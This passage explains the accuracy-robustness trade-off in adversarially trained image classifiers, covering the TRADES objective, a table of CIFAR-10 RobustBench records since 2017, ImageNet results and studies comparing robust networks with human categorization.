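No classifier in this example can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. After the attack, a typical +1 input looks exactly like one of the 5% of −1 inputs whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label at least 80% of those misleading inputs −1, so it labels at most 20% of the attacked typical inputs correctly. The full calculation limits its robust accuracy to 19%, or to 1.9% if its clean accuracy is 99.9%.

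If the goals conflict, a trainer needs a way to weigh them. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this in 2019, with one term for accuracy on clean images and one for stability under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. This is still a min-max problem with PGD solving the inner part, but the attacker now tries to change the network's output as much as possible, whatever the true label is. The weight β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.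 Like PGD training, the method isn't immune to gradient masking, which can occur at some settings, according to work cited in *Auto-ART* (2026).

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, more than three times the 0.063 (2ε) at which the ε-balls around them would touch. So some classifier must be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

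The distances show that some function fits the sample, but not that a classifier can be accurate and robust on new images. In so many dimensions, almost any finite sample is well separated. In the artificial problem with 10,000 weak features, for example, two random inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of them, yet accuracy and robustness still conflict.

The history of trained networks is better evidence that much of the early loss in accuracy was avoidable. Between the MIT network and the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by nearly 30 points and clean accuracy from 87.14% to 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison.

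Most robust networks still lose more than that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary ones. Robust networks that had an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design lost an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about six points above the most robust networks, but robustness accounts for only part of that gap because the ordinary classifiers also have better designs and far more training data.

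A trainer can also recover clean accuracy by combining two networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on the leaderboard, mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. It correctly classifies 95.19% of clean images and 69.71% of attacked ones.

### The record since 2017

These are the main gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using the lowest value that RobustBench lists for each network. The first TRADES network was tested at a slightly smaller limit of 7.9/255.

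| Year | Objective | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original min-max | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | Separate terms for accuracy and stability | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Original min-max | Early stopping, wider network | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | TRADES | Larger network, new selection of photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
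| 2021 | TRADES | Pasting patches of images into one another | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2021 | TRADES | 100 million generated images, no extra photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | TRADES | Better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | TRADES | More computation, balanced by scaling laws | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these still ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026. A version with the MeanSparse operation scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed around that operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Every network in the table trained on attacks generated against its current weights. Most used TRADES instead of the original objective, but the early-stopping results suggest that this change explains little of the progress. Networks trained only on the original 50,000 images can achieve about 14 of the 30 points of improvement, and the rest required additional images.

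On ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. When Croce and Hein tested a PGD-trained network there in 2020, it classified 63.4% of clean images correctly and 27.6% under AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracy among the RobustBench networks that Bunzel surveyed in 2026 is 62.12%. Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million weights, reached 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images and 79.7% accuracy on clean images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the two robust accuracies are effectively equal. Swin-L was still trained with PGD, using only three steps, but with a newer network design, a long training run and stronger random alterations of the training images.

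### Comparison with people

People still classify attacked images much more accurately than the best networks do, as Bartoldson and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 showed. But some of the altered images in that test no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The perturbation set at ε = 8/255 therefore evidently contains changes that make the label wrong, and the min-max objective penalizes a network for agreeing with people on those images.

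A network could also resist small perturbations and still divide images into classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images that don't stay close to any photograph. For every pair among four robust ImageNet networks, including Swin-L, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each.

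On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, each network gave the same answer as an individual person about half the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched that person's answer at least 85% of the time. The networks' lower figure is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with each person, so their average had to be 50%.

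The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues selected the pictures to make robust networks disagree, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.
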